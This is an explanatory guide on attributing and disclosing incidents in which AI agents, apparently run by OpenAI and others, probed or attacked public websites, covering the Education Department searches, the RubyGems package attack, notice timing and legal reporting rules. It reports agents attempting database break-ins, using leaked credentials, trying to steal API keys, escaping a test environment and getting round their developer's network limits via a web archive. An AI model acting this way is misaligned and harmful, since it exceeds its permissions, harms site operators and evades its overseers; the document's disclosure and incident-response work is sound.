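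The 30 September report adds records from Arquivo.pt, including the requests to the Education Department. More than 10,000 of the about 200,000 requests had a tag beginning with "oai". Of these, 99.6% used a combination of search settings for year, measure and state that matches one DeepSearchQA question.

This is good evidence of the task, but the percentage may seem more exact than it is. The tagged request that Cable and colleagues link to as an example uses codes for a different year, measure and state from those in the question. They note that agents often tried codes to find the right ones, which could explain the difference. Knowing how many requests had exactly the right codes would help.

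The tag may not have been meant as a signature either. In the same example, the digits after "oai" match a timestamp of 08:03:28 UTC, 17 seconds before the archive made its copy. The agent may have added the tag to make the address unique, so that the archive would fetch a fresh page. "OAI" also stands for the Open Archives Initiative, which has standards that libraries use to share catalogue records, though that meaning is unlikely on a school statistics site.

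An inference log for this case might look like this:

| What the archive shows | Inference | Competing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that fit one DeepSearchQA question | Agents were trying to answer it | Somebody was researching the same comparison, though hardly with 200,000 requests |
| More than 10,000 requests tagged "oai" | OpenAI ran the agents | Another developer's model took itself for OpenAI's |
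| Most requests have no such tag | The same deployer sent these too | Several deployers were running the same public question |
| An attempted attack, also untagged, among the searches | One of these agents sent it | Someone else was using the archive's public fetching service |

Cable and colleagues report the tag and the matching question for these requests but don't name a deployer. The 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada concerned divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and the service answered the 13 attempted attacks with only a blank record. Here they say explicitly that they don't confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents from around the same time, but other developers' agents could use them too.

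Public websites also receive a lot of hostile traffic unrelated to AI agents. Canada's signals intelligence agency, quoted in BetaKit's *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt*, said government sites routinely get requests like these, so thirteen probes in a website's logs would mean little by themselves. These thirteen stand out because they came through the same archive as the searches for divorce records.

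Cable and colleagues found no sign in either set of records that agents had obtained non-public information, but gaps in the records could hide a successful attack. In Australia, the scans showed agents downloading a public file from a health institute's test server. Mint reports that Australia's acting prime minister said an OpenAI agent had also reached non-public files on a separate Medicare statistics portal.

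### Asymmetric Security's 48-hour investigation

Majid and colleagues spent 48 hours on many of the same public records and published their findings on 1 October. They describe "successful access to staging environments" (versions of a website used for testing before release) run by operators including the Australian health institute, Data USA and the UN trade body. That sounds more serious than the minor, apparently failed attempt in Australia that Cable and colleagues described.

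The two accounts are compatible. The agents reached servers that weren't meant for public use, and some of these returned data, but as far as Majid and colleagues know, the data was all public. "Access" is a fair word for this as long as the report also explains what the agents got. Otherwise, readers could easily assume the agents stole something.

Majid and colleagues also found requests for configuration files and backup copies on Climate Reanalyzer, a climate data site, but no sign that the requests had succeeded. They warn that some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible, so public data can't rule out access to sensitive information. Transluce gives a similar warning. These warnings give operators a reason to check their own logs, even if the public evidence looks harmless.

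The second investigation adds little independent evidence about who ran the agents. Majid and colleagues set out to examine "reported rogue OpenAI agent activity", so they began with other people's attribution. They also used records that earlier researchers had linked to the company. Because both reports rely on the same archive, they could repeat the same mistake.

### Other people's data

The collusion.wiki researchers tried to remove all personal information before releasing their data. They included only posts that they believed came from agents, plus the moderators' deletions of those posts. Willison turned the release into a searchable database within hours. Once others have copied the data, the publisher can't withdraw a name it missed, so redaction has to come before release. Redaction should cover email addresses, visitors' network addresses, passwords, and any personal details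 that agents copied from other sites.

Leaving out human traffic protects visitors, but it makes the findings harder to check. If the researchers mistook a person's odd username for an agent's, readers can't catch the error by looking for similar names among the excluded posts. A good compromise is to publish the sorting rule and the number of excluded records, and let an independent reviewer examine the originals in confidence.

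In the EU, a network address can count as personal data if someone can reasonably link it to a person. A researcher covered by EU data-protection law then needs a legal basis for using logs that contain the address, and should collect and keep no more than she needs. Exemptions for research and journalism vary by country. She can encrypt the original logs, restrict who can open them and delete them on a set date, unless an investigation requires her to keep them longer.

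The visits inferred to be from OpenAI staff are the hardest to attribute. Thirteen of the addresses were registered to the company, and the researchers ascribed another 42 to employees because the browsing looked very similar. Similar browsing is weaker evidence than registration, since a contractor or another investigator might have read the same pages in the same order. The 4 September version called the visiting addresses "OpenAI-related", but the 22 September version made the stronger claim that they were "OpenAI employee" addresses.

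Using the 13 registered addresses is fair, because they are enough to suggest that people at the company had seen the wiki by late June. The other 42 suggest that the knowledge had spread, but they are more likely to be people's home connections, so it would have been better to leave them out or report only a rough total marked as uncertain. A whole office can also share one address, so the number of addresses may not match the number of people.

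### Saying how sure one is

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different readers. In the UK government's yardstick for intelligence analysts, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80–90%. Rowan H-J doesn't give a number for the same phrase. A report should define its terms and apply them separately to the task, the deployer and the model. The following scale would suit most cases:

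| Wording | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The deployer has acknowledged the activity, or its own records establish it | OpenAI ran the agents on DseWiki; Tencent ran the agents that targeted Amap |
| Highly likely (over 80%) | At least two independent kinds of evidence agree, and the alternatives look weak | OpenAI ran the agents that scanned UNCTADstat |
| Likely (55–80%) | The evidence points one way, but the clues may share a cause or a plausible alternative remains | OpenAI ran the agents that searched the Education Department's site |
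| Consistent with | Only the tactics, targets or timing are similar | OpenAI ran the agents that probed Library and Archives Canada |
| Unknown | The evidence doesn't favour any candidate | Who ran the agents that answered the Erroll Garner question |

The percentages are judgements, and the "likely" rating for the Education Department is more cautious than some readers might choose. "Consistent with" is the easiest wording to misuse, because it can become an accusation in a headline. If the evidence supports nothing stronger, the company's name should stay out of the title and summary.

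For the Education Department, the finding could read: "It is highly likely that agents sent these requests to answer a DeepSearchQA question. It is likely that OpenAI ran them. The model is unknown, and public records can't show what the agents did by other routes."

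## Telling the site operator and the agent's developer

A researcher can send a useful warning before she knows whose agents she has found, because a site operator can check its logs and close a weak point whoever was responsible. How soon she should send it depends on three questions:

- Is the activity still going on?
- Did the agents reach non-public data or change anything?
- Can the recipient act on the warning?

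### How soon to send a notice

A researcher can rarely tell from public records that agents have stopped, because the agents may have moved to a route that leaves no public trace. When the traces are as recent as the week-old scans that Cable and colleagues published, the researcher should assume the activity is continuing.

It can be hard to decide whether an agent reached non-public data. In the Census Bureau case, according to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*, the agents got public data by using developer credentials they had found online. Using someone's credentials should count as reaching non-public data even if the data is public, because the owner has to replace the credentials. After an attempted attack, it is often unknown whether the agent reached non-public data, and it is safer to treat it as if it did.

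The researcher should immediately send a short message to anyone who can act on it right away, even if her analysis isn't finished. A careful notice a few days later is better for recipients who can only help explain what happened. The times below apply to recipients who can act, and they start when the researcher has good reason to think she is seeing something other than ordinary hostile traffic.

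| Still going on? | Non-public data or changes? | First notice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or probably | Yes or unknown | Within an hour, by phone as well as email | Judgement |
| Yes or probably | No | The same day | Judgement |
| No | Yes or unknown | Within 24 hours | Borrowed from Belgian law on security flaws |
| No | No | Within a week | Judgement |

Belgium sets a limit of 24 hours for a first notice and 72 hours for a full one. These are among the few published norms for how soon to give notice, and a researcher working alone could probably meet both.

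Most published deadlines limit how long a finder waits between telling the vendor and telling the public. Anthropic, for example, aims for a patch or mitigation within 7 days if attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Otherwise it aims to publish details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. These deadlines don't limit how long a researcher waits before telling the vendor, so she could keep a finding to herself for three months and still meet all of them.

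### Who should hear first

The site operator can protect itself, the deployer can stop the agents, and a relay service can close the route the agents are using. In most of the 2026 cases the deployer was also the developer, so a researcher usually has to choose between telling the site operator and telling the developer.

The site operator has a good claim to be told first, because it bears the risk and warning it doesn't require identifying the agents correctly. It may also be losing evidence. On Debian and Ubuntu, two common server systems, the Apache and nginx web servers keep about 14 days of logs by default. A small site with those settings can't check a report about something that happened three months ago.

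A developer that hears first can also control what the operator learns. OpenAI staff knew about the agents on DseWiki for weeks before outsiders made the matter public. Researchers quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community its agents were behind the attack.

The main reason to tell the developer immediately is that it can stop the agents everywhere at once, as probably happened with DseWiki and urlquery.net, while a site operator can protect only one site. Early contact also gives researchers a chance to ask the developer to keep transcripts that it may otherwise delete routinely.

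Some researchers may worry that a warning will prompt someone to delete the records. A developer that fears a lawsuit could ask a relay service to take down its public scans. People also delete evidence for good reasons. DseWiki's moderator was removing unwanted posts, and RubyGems removed more than 500 malicious packages within days of being attacked. Saving the public records before sending the warning avoids most of this risk. Staying silent wouldn't protect the developer's private records, and a dated request to preserve them makes a later deletion harder to excuse.

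While agents are active, the researcher should save what evidence she can in a few minutes, then warn the operator, the likely developer and any relay service, in that order, within the same hour. If the activity is clearly over, she can give the operator a day to say whether any details of its systems should be left out of the report to the developer.

Sometimes the researcher can't identify the agent's developer. On 14 October, Transluce's volunteer blog described possible agents searching five historical newspaper archives through urlquery.net, with the model and operator unknown. In such cases, the relay service becomes the second party to notify, after the site operator, because it may be the only one that can stop the traffic at more than one site. It should be able to block requests to the affected sites without shutting out the people who use it to check suspicious links.

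If there is only weak evidence pointing to several developers, the researcher can write to each one separately and ask whether the traffic is theirs. Each message doesn't need to mention the other companies. Anthropic already asks for separate reports to each organisation when a flaw affects several AI services.

### What to put in the notice

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) group the causes of incidents into three kinds: how developers built the system, the conditions it ran in, and errors in how the agent understood or carried out its task. They say an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools to tell these causes apart.

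An outside researcher usually has part of the activity log and can only guess at the rest. Ezell and colleagues note that public data leaves out an agent's written reasoning and browser history, which can be essential for finding the cause. The researcher therefore can't explain the incident in a notice, but can give the recipient enough detail to find the matching records and ask the developer to keep those that only the developer holds.

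A full notice should cover:

- **Times.** The first and last known requests, in UTC, and whether the activity seems to be continuing.
- **Addresses.** The pages the agents requested, and the network addresses or relay service the requests came from.
- **Sample requests.** Three to five typical ones, plus any that look like attacks.
- **Confidence.** Separate ratings for the task, the deployer and the model.
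- **What is unknown.** Above all, whether an attack worked and whether the agents also used other routes.
- **How to verify it.** A time range to search in the recipient's own logs, text to look for, and roughly how many matches to expect.
- **What happens next.** What the researcher is asking for, whom else she has told, and any date on which she plans to publish.

Some of these fields come from ordinary flaw reports. OpenAI's policy for flaws in other people's software calls for a summary of the impact, the affected versions, and steps to reproduce the problem where possible. Cascadia's *Disclosure Policy*, which follows guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls for the website, address or page where someone can observe the flaw. Steps to reproduce are unsuitable here because repeating an agent's request may repeat an attack. The recipient can instead verify the report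 by searching the logs, without sending any requests.

The researcher should also be careful when emailing samples of the agent's requests. Many mail systems automatically open links in incoming messages to check them, so a working link could send the agent's request to the site again. The researcher should break up the address so it no longer works as a link, or offer to send the samples in an encrypted file.

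Each of the three recipients should get a different report. The developer needs times, source addresses and any tags, but doesn't need to know about a security hole in the operator's website. The relay service needs the times and the target. Only the operator needs everything, including anything the agents may have exposed.

OpenAI has a security engineer review each of its own reports before it goes out. A researcher working alone should ask someone to check the full notice for wrong dates and overclaiming, but shouldn't delay an urgent first message for this check. The urgent message can be three sentences long, but only if she states in it what she hasn't yet checked.

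### Finding someone who can act

Many websites publish a file called security.txt, which gives a contact address for security reports. It belongs in a folder called ".well-known" at the top level of the site. Under the internet standard for these files, each one must have an expiry date, preferably less than a year ahead. But one file collected by FireBounty (2025), a directory of disclosure policies, doesn't expire until 2035, and its contact address uses a different domain from the website. An address like that is worth checking against the site's own contact page.

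If there is no such file, the researcher can check the site's vulnerability disclosure policy, then try the site's general contact details, the company that hosts it, and the national response team, a public body that helps organisations deal with cyber incidents. The researcher should avoid public bug trackers, as OpenAI does by default, because a public message could draw attackers to a weakness before anyone has fixed it.

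Some operators have stopped reading unsolicited reports. Superthread closed its reporting programme in June, citing the poor quality of the reports it received (*Vulnerability disclosure policy*, 2026). A notice about live agents therefore has to look different from a speculative bug report. The subject line can include the website's name, the time of the latest request and the words "not a bounty claim".

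A developer can be harder to contact than a site operator. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* argues that outsiders often have no way to report jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Where a channel exists, the developer may require an overly broad non-disclosure agreement. The article proposes a clearinghouse to receive these reports and pass them to the affected companies. Researchers should not sign such an agreement just to deliver a warning. They can write to the developer's security address and begin by saying that its agents may be active on someone else's website.

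If nobody answers, the next step depends on the harm. During an ongoing intrusion, an hour or two of silence is enough to justify calling the hosting company and the national response team. For an old lookup that did no damage, a reminder after three days and another after a week would be reasonable. These intervals are judgements too.

Some organisations go public sooner. dxw's *Responsible disclosure policy* commits the British digital agency to publishing a flaw immediately if it can't find any way to contact the vendor. That may help people who can stop using the faulty software, but it makes less sense for a single website, whose operator may then learn of the weakness from an attacker. If a vendor doesn't respond or doesn't consent, OpenAI allows itself to report a flaw to a national response team, to other bodies that handle such reports, or to the public.

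When a single volunteer runs the site, a long technical notice may be worse than a short one. The researcher should ask for one thing first, explain in plain words how to do it, and offer to talk by phone. She shouldn't ask the volunteer to leave unwanted pages online as evidence, but can suggest saving a copy before deleting them. If the volunteer offers her an administrator's password, she should decline, because it would give her access to visitors' data and make her actions harder to tell from the agents'.

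### The RubyGems attack

The attack on the code library RubyGems shows that a late notice can still be useful, but also that delay can do harm. Agents published the first package on 5 May 2026 and submitted more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May. According to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, whose headline wrongly credits the finding to RubyGems, the packages contained instructions that ran on the servers of RubyDoc.info. RubyDoc.info is a separate service that automatically builds documentation for new packages. The agents used those servers to fetch public documents from UK council websites, then put the results into new packages.

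RubyGems noticed quickly. On 12 May a member of its security team announced a major attack, and RubyGems stopped new sign-ups for four days. It didn't know who was responsible or why anyone would go to such trouble for public documents. Security companies that studied the packages were puzzled too.

Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) published *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* on 11 September. They credit Jonas Wiedermann-Möller with first noticing that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. Before publishing, they talked with both RubyGems and RubyDoc.info. These were the right two parties to contact because the agents had used one as a relay and tried to break into the other. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own.

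The most useful part of their work for RubyGems concerned an attack its team had not known to look for in May. On 12 May the agents had used a then-unknown flaw in the RubyGems server to try to steal users' API keys, which let people publish packages under their own names. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, links to the security advisory about the flaw, dated 22 July. If anyone had recognised the attempt in May and told RubyGems, it could have fixed the flaw about ten weeks sooner.

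RubyGems told Kitts and colleagues that the method could have worked only if a user with the right software version had logged in through a particular server within an hour of the attack. The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* reports that RubyGems investigated and found no evidence that the attempts succeeded. RubyGems also couldn't determine whether AI agents had made the packages. OpenAI's statement in the article describes benign tasks and public information, and doesn't mention the keys.

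Willison sees two possible reasons for OpenAI's silence before September, and considers both bad. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew about the attack and chose not to tell RubyGems. Another possibility is that OpenAI's review hadn't yet reached back to May. In each case, an outside researcher shouldn't assume the developer has already warned the operator.

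### How long the notices took

Cells in the table are blank where the date, or the number of days that depends on it, isn't public. The days are counted from the event, so they don't show how long anyone who knew about it waited.

| Affected site | Event (2026) | Discovery | Notice to the operator | Publication | Days from event to notice | Days from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
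| US Department of Education | 17 June | | 25 September | 25 September (press); 30 September (full report) | 100 | 100; 105 |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | | | 30 September | | 125 and 113 |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | | | 23 September | | 94–95 |
| RubyGems | 5 May–18 June | 12 May (the attack, by RubyGems) | | 12 May (the attack); 11 September (link to OpenAI) | | 7; 129 from the first package |
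| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | | 10 September | 23 September | 72–101 | 85–114 |

The 100 days in the Education Department case may not be as bad as they look. Cable and colleagues describe the discovery as a follow-up to their report of 23 September, so they may have found the requests only a day or two before telling the department. But Global News coverage shows that Transluce described the attempted hack publicly the same day the department heard about it, so the department had less than a day's private warning. The full report came out five days later. By then the department had finished a review and found no impact, but a smaller operator might have needed those five days just to locate its logs.

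In the Medicare case, the notice came from the agent's developer, OpenAI. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, the agent got into the portal in June, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian authorities until 10 September. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records.

If OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 9 September, it gave notice promptly, but its monitoring had missed the intrusion for more than two months. If it knew in June, it left a government unable to check its own system all summer. Developers and researchers could prevent this kind of doubt by giving the date of discovery in every notice.

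No public information shows whether anyone warned the Canadian archives or the Australian institute before the reports about them came out, so the blanks in those rows mean "unknown." OpenAI's notice to Australia may also have covered the institute, since the prime minister spoke of several government websites.

### Testing Transluce's disclosure policy

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) dates from 27 August, four weeks before the organisation's first report on agents using public websites. The policy covers two kinds of flaws that Transluce discovers while evaluating AI systems. A security vulnerability is a reproducible weakness that attackers could use to cause harm soon and that has a feasible technical fix. Transluce generally tells the developer about a vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to a longer delay. Behavioural flaws are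 most other problems with how models act, and Transluce decides case by case whether to tell the developer about them before publishing.

An agent that sends 200,000 requests to a school statistics site fits the behavioural category better. Here Transluce considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during a short private delay, and whether secrecy in the meantime helps or harms the public. If the agent is still running, these factors strongly favour telling the developer, who can end the run within hours. Once the run is over, the same factors give the developer much less reason to expect a delay before publication.

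The policy doesn't cover telling the operators of affected sites, so Transluce went beyond its own policy when it warned the Education Department. The policy wouldn't have required a warning to the Canadian archives or the Australian institute either. Other researchers investigated RubyGems. If they had followed Transluce's policy, they would have notified OpenAI about the agents' behaviour. But the policy wouldn't have covered the flaw that exposed users' keys, because that flaw was in RubyGems' server rather than in an AI system.

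The 60-day limit doesn't help with any of this, because it starts when the developer receives notice. The policy also lets Transluce withhold advance notice from developers that have no reasonable disclosure policy or that retaliate against researchers. That exception is fair to a hostile company in an ordinary evaluation, but it shouldn't apply while the company's agents are active on someone else's website, because withholding notice would harm the site operator.

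These gaps are easy to fix. Guardian Project's *Researcher Disclosure Policy* covers flaws its team finds in other people's software, infrastructure and services. Transluce could add a similar commitment to its own policy to tell any affected site operator within 24 hours of finding an attempted attack, and the likely deployer at the same time if the agents may still be running.

### An invented case, hour by hour

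Suppose a researcher is reading the public records of a page-preview service one Friday. She finds that since 06:00 UTC the service has sent 4,320 requests to a small museum's catalogue, or about nine a minute. Seven of the requests seem aimed at the staff area, and one of those apparently opened a page that isn't public.

- **14:00.** She copies the relevant records and sends a list of their hashes to a colleague. She doesn't open the staff page herself.
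- **14:20.** The activity is continuing and has probably reached non-public data, so she has an hour at most. The museum has no security.txt file or disclosure policy, but its website gives a volunteer's phone number and an email address. She leaves a voicemail and sends the short notice below.
- **14:35.** A tag in the requests weakly suggests one developer. She sends its security team the times, the tag and the name of the preview service, and asks whether the agents are theirs. If so, she wants the company to stop them and keep the transcripts. She doesn't mention the staff page.
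- **14:45.** She tells the preview service, which blocks requests to the museum at 15:30. The public records go quiet.
- **16:00.** Nobody at the museum has replied, so she contacts its hosting company and the national response team.
- **17:10.** The volunteer calls. At her suggestion, he saves the server logs and then takes the staff area offline. He offers her his password, and she declines it.
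- **18:00.** He searches the logs for the times she gave him. Requests have been arriving directly from a cloud provider since 15:34, four minutes after the block. With his permission, she sends those addresses to the developer.
- **18:50.** The developer replies that it has stopped a run. The museum's logs show the last request at 18:41.
- **Saturday, 10:00.** She sends each party its full notice, with a correction: three of the seven suspicious requests were for ordinary public pages. The staff page listed the home phone numbers of 11 volunteers, so the museum needs to find out whether it has a legal duty to report the exposure.

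Her first message to the museum read:

> Automated requests are reaching your catalogue right now, and one seems to have opened a staff page at 13:42 UTC. Please save your server logs, then take the staff area offline if you can. I found this in public records and have not sent anything to your site. I don't yet know who is responsible. My phone number is below, and you can check it on my website.

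If the developer had denied that the agents were its own, she would have passed the denial on to the museum and sent the cloud provider the addresses and times of the direct requests. The provider could have identified the customer and suspended the account, even if it wouldn't tell her who it was.

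## When to report to regulators and government cyber agencies

A researcher who finds someone else's AI agent misbehaving usually has no legal duty to report it to a government. The main reporting laws bind the developer whose model misbehaved or the operator whose site the agent accessed. An outsider can report voluntarily, but most agencies built their reporting channels for software flaws, intrusions or data breaches, and an agent's behaviour may be none of these.

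An employment contract, a grant or a professional licence may, however, require a report. In Belgium, a researcher can lose her legal protection if she doesn't notify the national cyber centre in time.

### What developers and site operators have to report

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

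In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. That duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have a similar duty, but the EU has postponed the underlying rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

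Site operators' reporting duties cover their own systems. US federal agencies must report a possible compromise to CISA within an hour. NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on network security, requires many public bodies and larger companies to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, an organisation must report a breach of personal data within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

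A researcher's warning can start an organisation's time limit for reporting a breach. Under the GDPR, the organisation has 72 hours from when it becomes aware of the breach, so a regulator may later want to know exactly when the warning arrived.

### A failed break-in under SB 53 and the EU AI Act

Suppose an agent is looking for a figure on a public statistics site. The site rejects its search, so the agent sends a few requests meant to get past the database filter. The filter blocks them, the agent sees only public data, and the site stays online. Public records of the Education Department case show something close to this.

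SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

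The failed break-in hurt nobody, which rules out the first three. The last is harder to rule out, because a lookup task isn't designed to provoke deception, and an agent that goes through a web archive to escape its developer's network limits has arguably got around a control. But it may have used an open route without deceiving anyone. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A blocked query about school statistics does not seem to make that more likely. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the Hugging Face attack, in which agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into a real company, clearly met every part of the definition.

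An outsider would struggle to prove deception anyway, because most of the evidence is in the developer's own logs.

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A blocked request leads to none of these. The Commission's voluntary code of practice gives developers who sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but no breach occurred here.

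If the agent had copied pupils' records, the EU answer might change, because data protection is a fundamental right there. The California answer would probably stay the same, because nobody was physically hurt.

Arnold and Llerena think this approach is backwards, because governments need reports to find out whether an incident was serious. They would base the duty to report on whether an event was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field or revealed a failure of safety or security. The failed break-in would probably qualify. Developers would have to file more reports, but each would take little work because the state laws currently require little beyond a date and a short summary.

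The network-security rules already fit these facts better. NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but was prevented or did not happen. People and organisations with no duty to report can still report a near miss to a national response team.

### Where an outsider can report

This section describes the rules as the legislatures adopted them. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, so anyone reporting in Europe should first check where to send the report.

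| Channel | What an outsider can report | Anonymity | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA (US) | Cyber incidents and software flaws | Federal agencies must accept anonymous reports of flaws in their systems; for anything else, ask first | CISA can warn the affected organisation and others at risk, but doesn't regulate AI developers |
| California Office of Emergency Services | A possible critical safety incident | The law doesn't list a name among the required details, but doesn't promise anonymity | The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's; it can pass them to other state bodies or the federal government |
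| EU AI Office | A suspected breach of the AI Act by a model's developer | Its whistleblower tool takes anonymous reports, but is meant for people with a work connection to the developer | The Commission can demand information and impose fines |
| National AI authorities in the EU | A suspected breach of the AI Act | Depends on the country | The authority takes the complaint into account when it supervises companies |
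| National response teams under NIS2 | Significant incidents, threats, near misses and flaws | Available on request for flaws; otherwise depends on the country | The team handles the report, but may deal with mandatory ones first |
| Response teams or ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, under the Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws, incidents and near misses that affect a hardware or software product | For flaws, as under NIS2 | For the most serious reports, the team informs the manufacturer |
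| EU data protection authorities | Exposed personal data | A formal complaint normally needs a name; rules for tips vary | The authority can investigate and fine the organisation that held the data |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Incidents, and flaws in government sites whose owner doesn't respond | Ask first | The centre can advise the operator, but is not a regulator |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre | Incidents and cybercrime, through its ReportCyber service | Ask first | The centre can advise the operator, and police may receive reports of crimes |
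| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Incidents and threats | Ask first | The centre can advise the operator; crimes are a matter for the police |

SB 53 is unusual in giving the public a way to report AI incidents specifically. But a report has to explain why the event qualifies and state whether the developer was using the model internally, and someone who has only web logs often can't do either. The failed break-in almost certainly doesn't qualify, so there is little point in reporting it.

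The EU channels also limit who can file a formal complaint. Only companies that build on a general-purpose model have a formal right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, although anyone can write to the office. Under the GDPR, a researcher can lodge a formal complaint only about the handling of her own data. If the exposed records belong to other people, she can send a tip, and the data protection authority decides whether to investigate.

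The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products, so it generally doesn't apply to a website by itself, though it may apply to the database software behind the site. Manufacturers' reporting duties started on 11 September 2026, but the provision on voluntary reports from outsiders applies only from 11 December 2027. Until then, a response team's existing channel for reporting flaws is the better choice.

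An agency also can't ask an anonymous researcher follow-up questions, such as which time zone her timestamps use. If she mainly wants to keep her name from the developer, she is usually better off giving it to the agency and asking in writing for confidentiality.

### The October practices on control incidents

On 16 October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes US technical standards, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or evaluating highly capable agents. The document refers to AI as "super intelligence" (SI), a term that a recent executive order told federal agencies to use, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

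National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed it to take, and so compromises the controls or rules, including implicit rules, of whoever runs it. A near miss falls short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, which targets a computer system, an SI control incident originates with the AI system.

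This definition fits the failed break-in much better than SB 53 does. Somebody asked the agent for a figure and presumably didn't want it to attack the site. A few blocked requests may not be "significant", but they would probably count at least as a near miss. However, the agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection, so the event would fall outside the definition if hidden text on a web page had told the agent to attack. An outsider reading the site's traffic might not be able to tell whether that had happened.

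The practices are written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate these agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as emphasising unreleased systems with reduced safeguards. The intended audience does not include a researcher who finds an agent in a web archive, but it may well include one who runs agents on long tasks with little supervision. It included Trajectory Labs, whose agents started probing Epoch's website four days after the document came out.

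Outsiders still have a small role in the practices. One recommendation is to set up inbound reporting channels, presumably so that people who notice a problem can tell the organisation. Another is to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. Read literally, the second recommendation wouldn't cover the statistics site, because the attack on it failed.

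The agencies also ask organisations to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, after making any legally required reports. They want the voluntary reports to explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as any damage. Independent researchers can rarely explain why an agent acted as it did, so CISA's ordinary incident channel suits them better.

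An executive of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's document leaves out the organisations that most need help. By his count, about half of the incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He advises affected organisations to treat the event as an intrusion and report it to CISA, the police, their industry's channels and any platform the agent abused. The advice is sound, although his company sells security services. A site operator doesn't need to determine whether an agent was "uninstructed" before reporting an attack.

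According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide, possibly with a separate part on AI systems that cause harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST also plans to examine what AI incident reports should contain.

### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft plan for an industry reporting channel called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a system for collecting confidential reports of incidents and near misses, identifying recurring failures and publishing guidance on how to prevent them.

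According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, the draft invites independent researchers to take part, and government agencies to join as observers without control. Members would have to report an incident if an AI system:

- got into or exploited someone else's system without authorisation;
- breached confidential information;
- kept probing a live target after "its operator" suspected that this was unauthorised.

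The last item might cover the failed break-in, but it is unclear whether "its operator" means the operator of the agent or of the target. Members would also report some near misses. Explaining that the agent had believed it was in a simulation would not exempt them from reporting.

Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send the exchange a confidential report within four business days. Where appropriate, a preliminary public report would follow within 30 days and an update on fixes within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

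These deadlines suit companies that hold the agent's logs. The draft also calls for members to preserve prompts, tool calls and credentials, which an outside researcher doesn't have. A researcher might contribute more by supplying publicly visible evidence than by joining on the same terms as a cloud provider.

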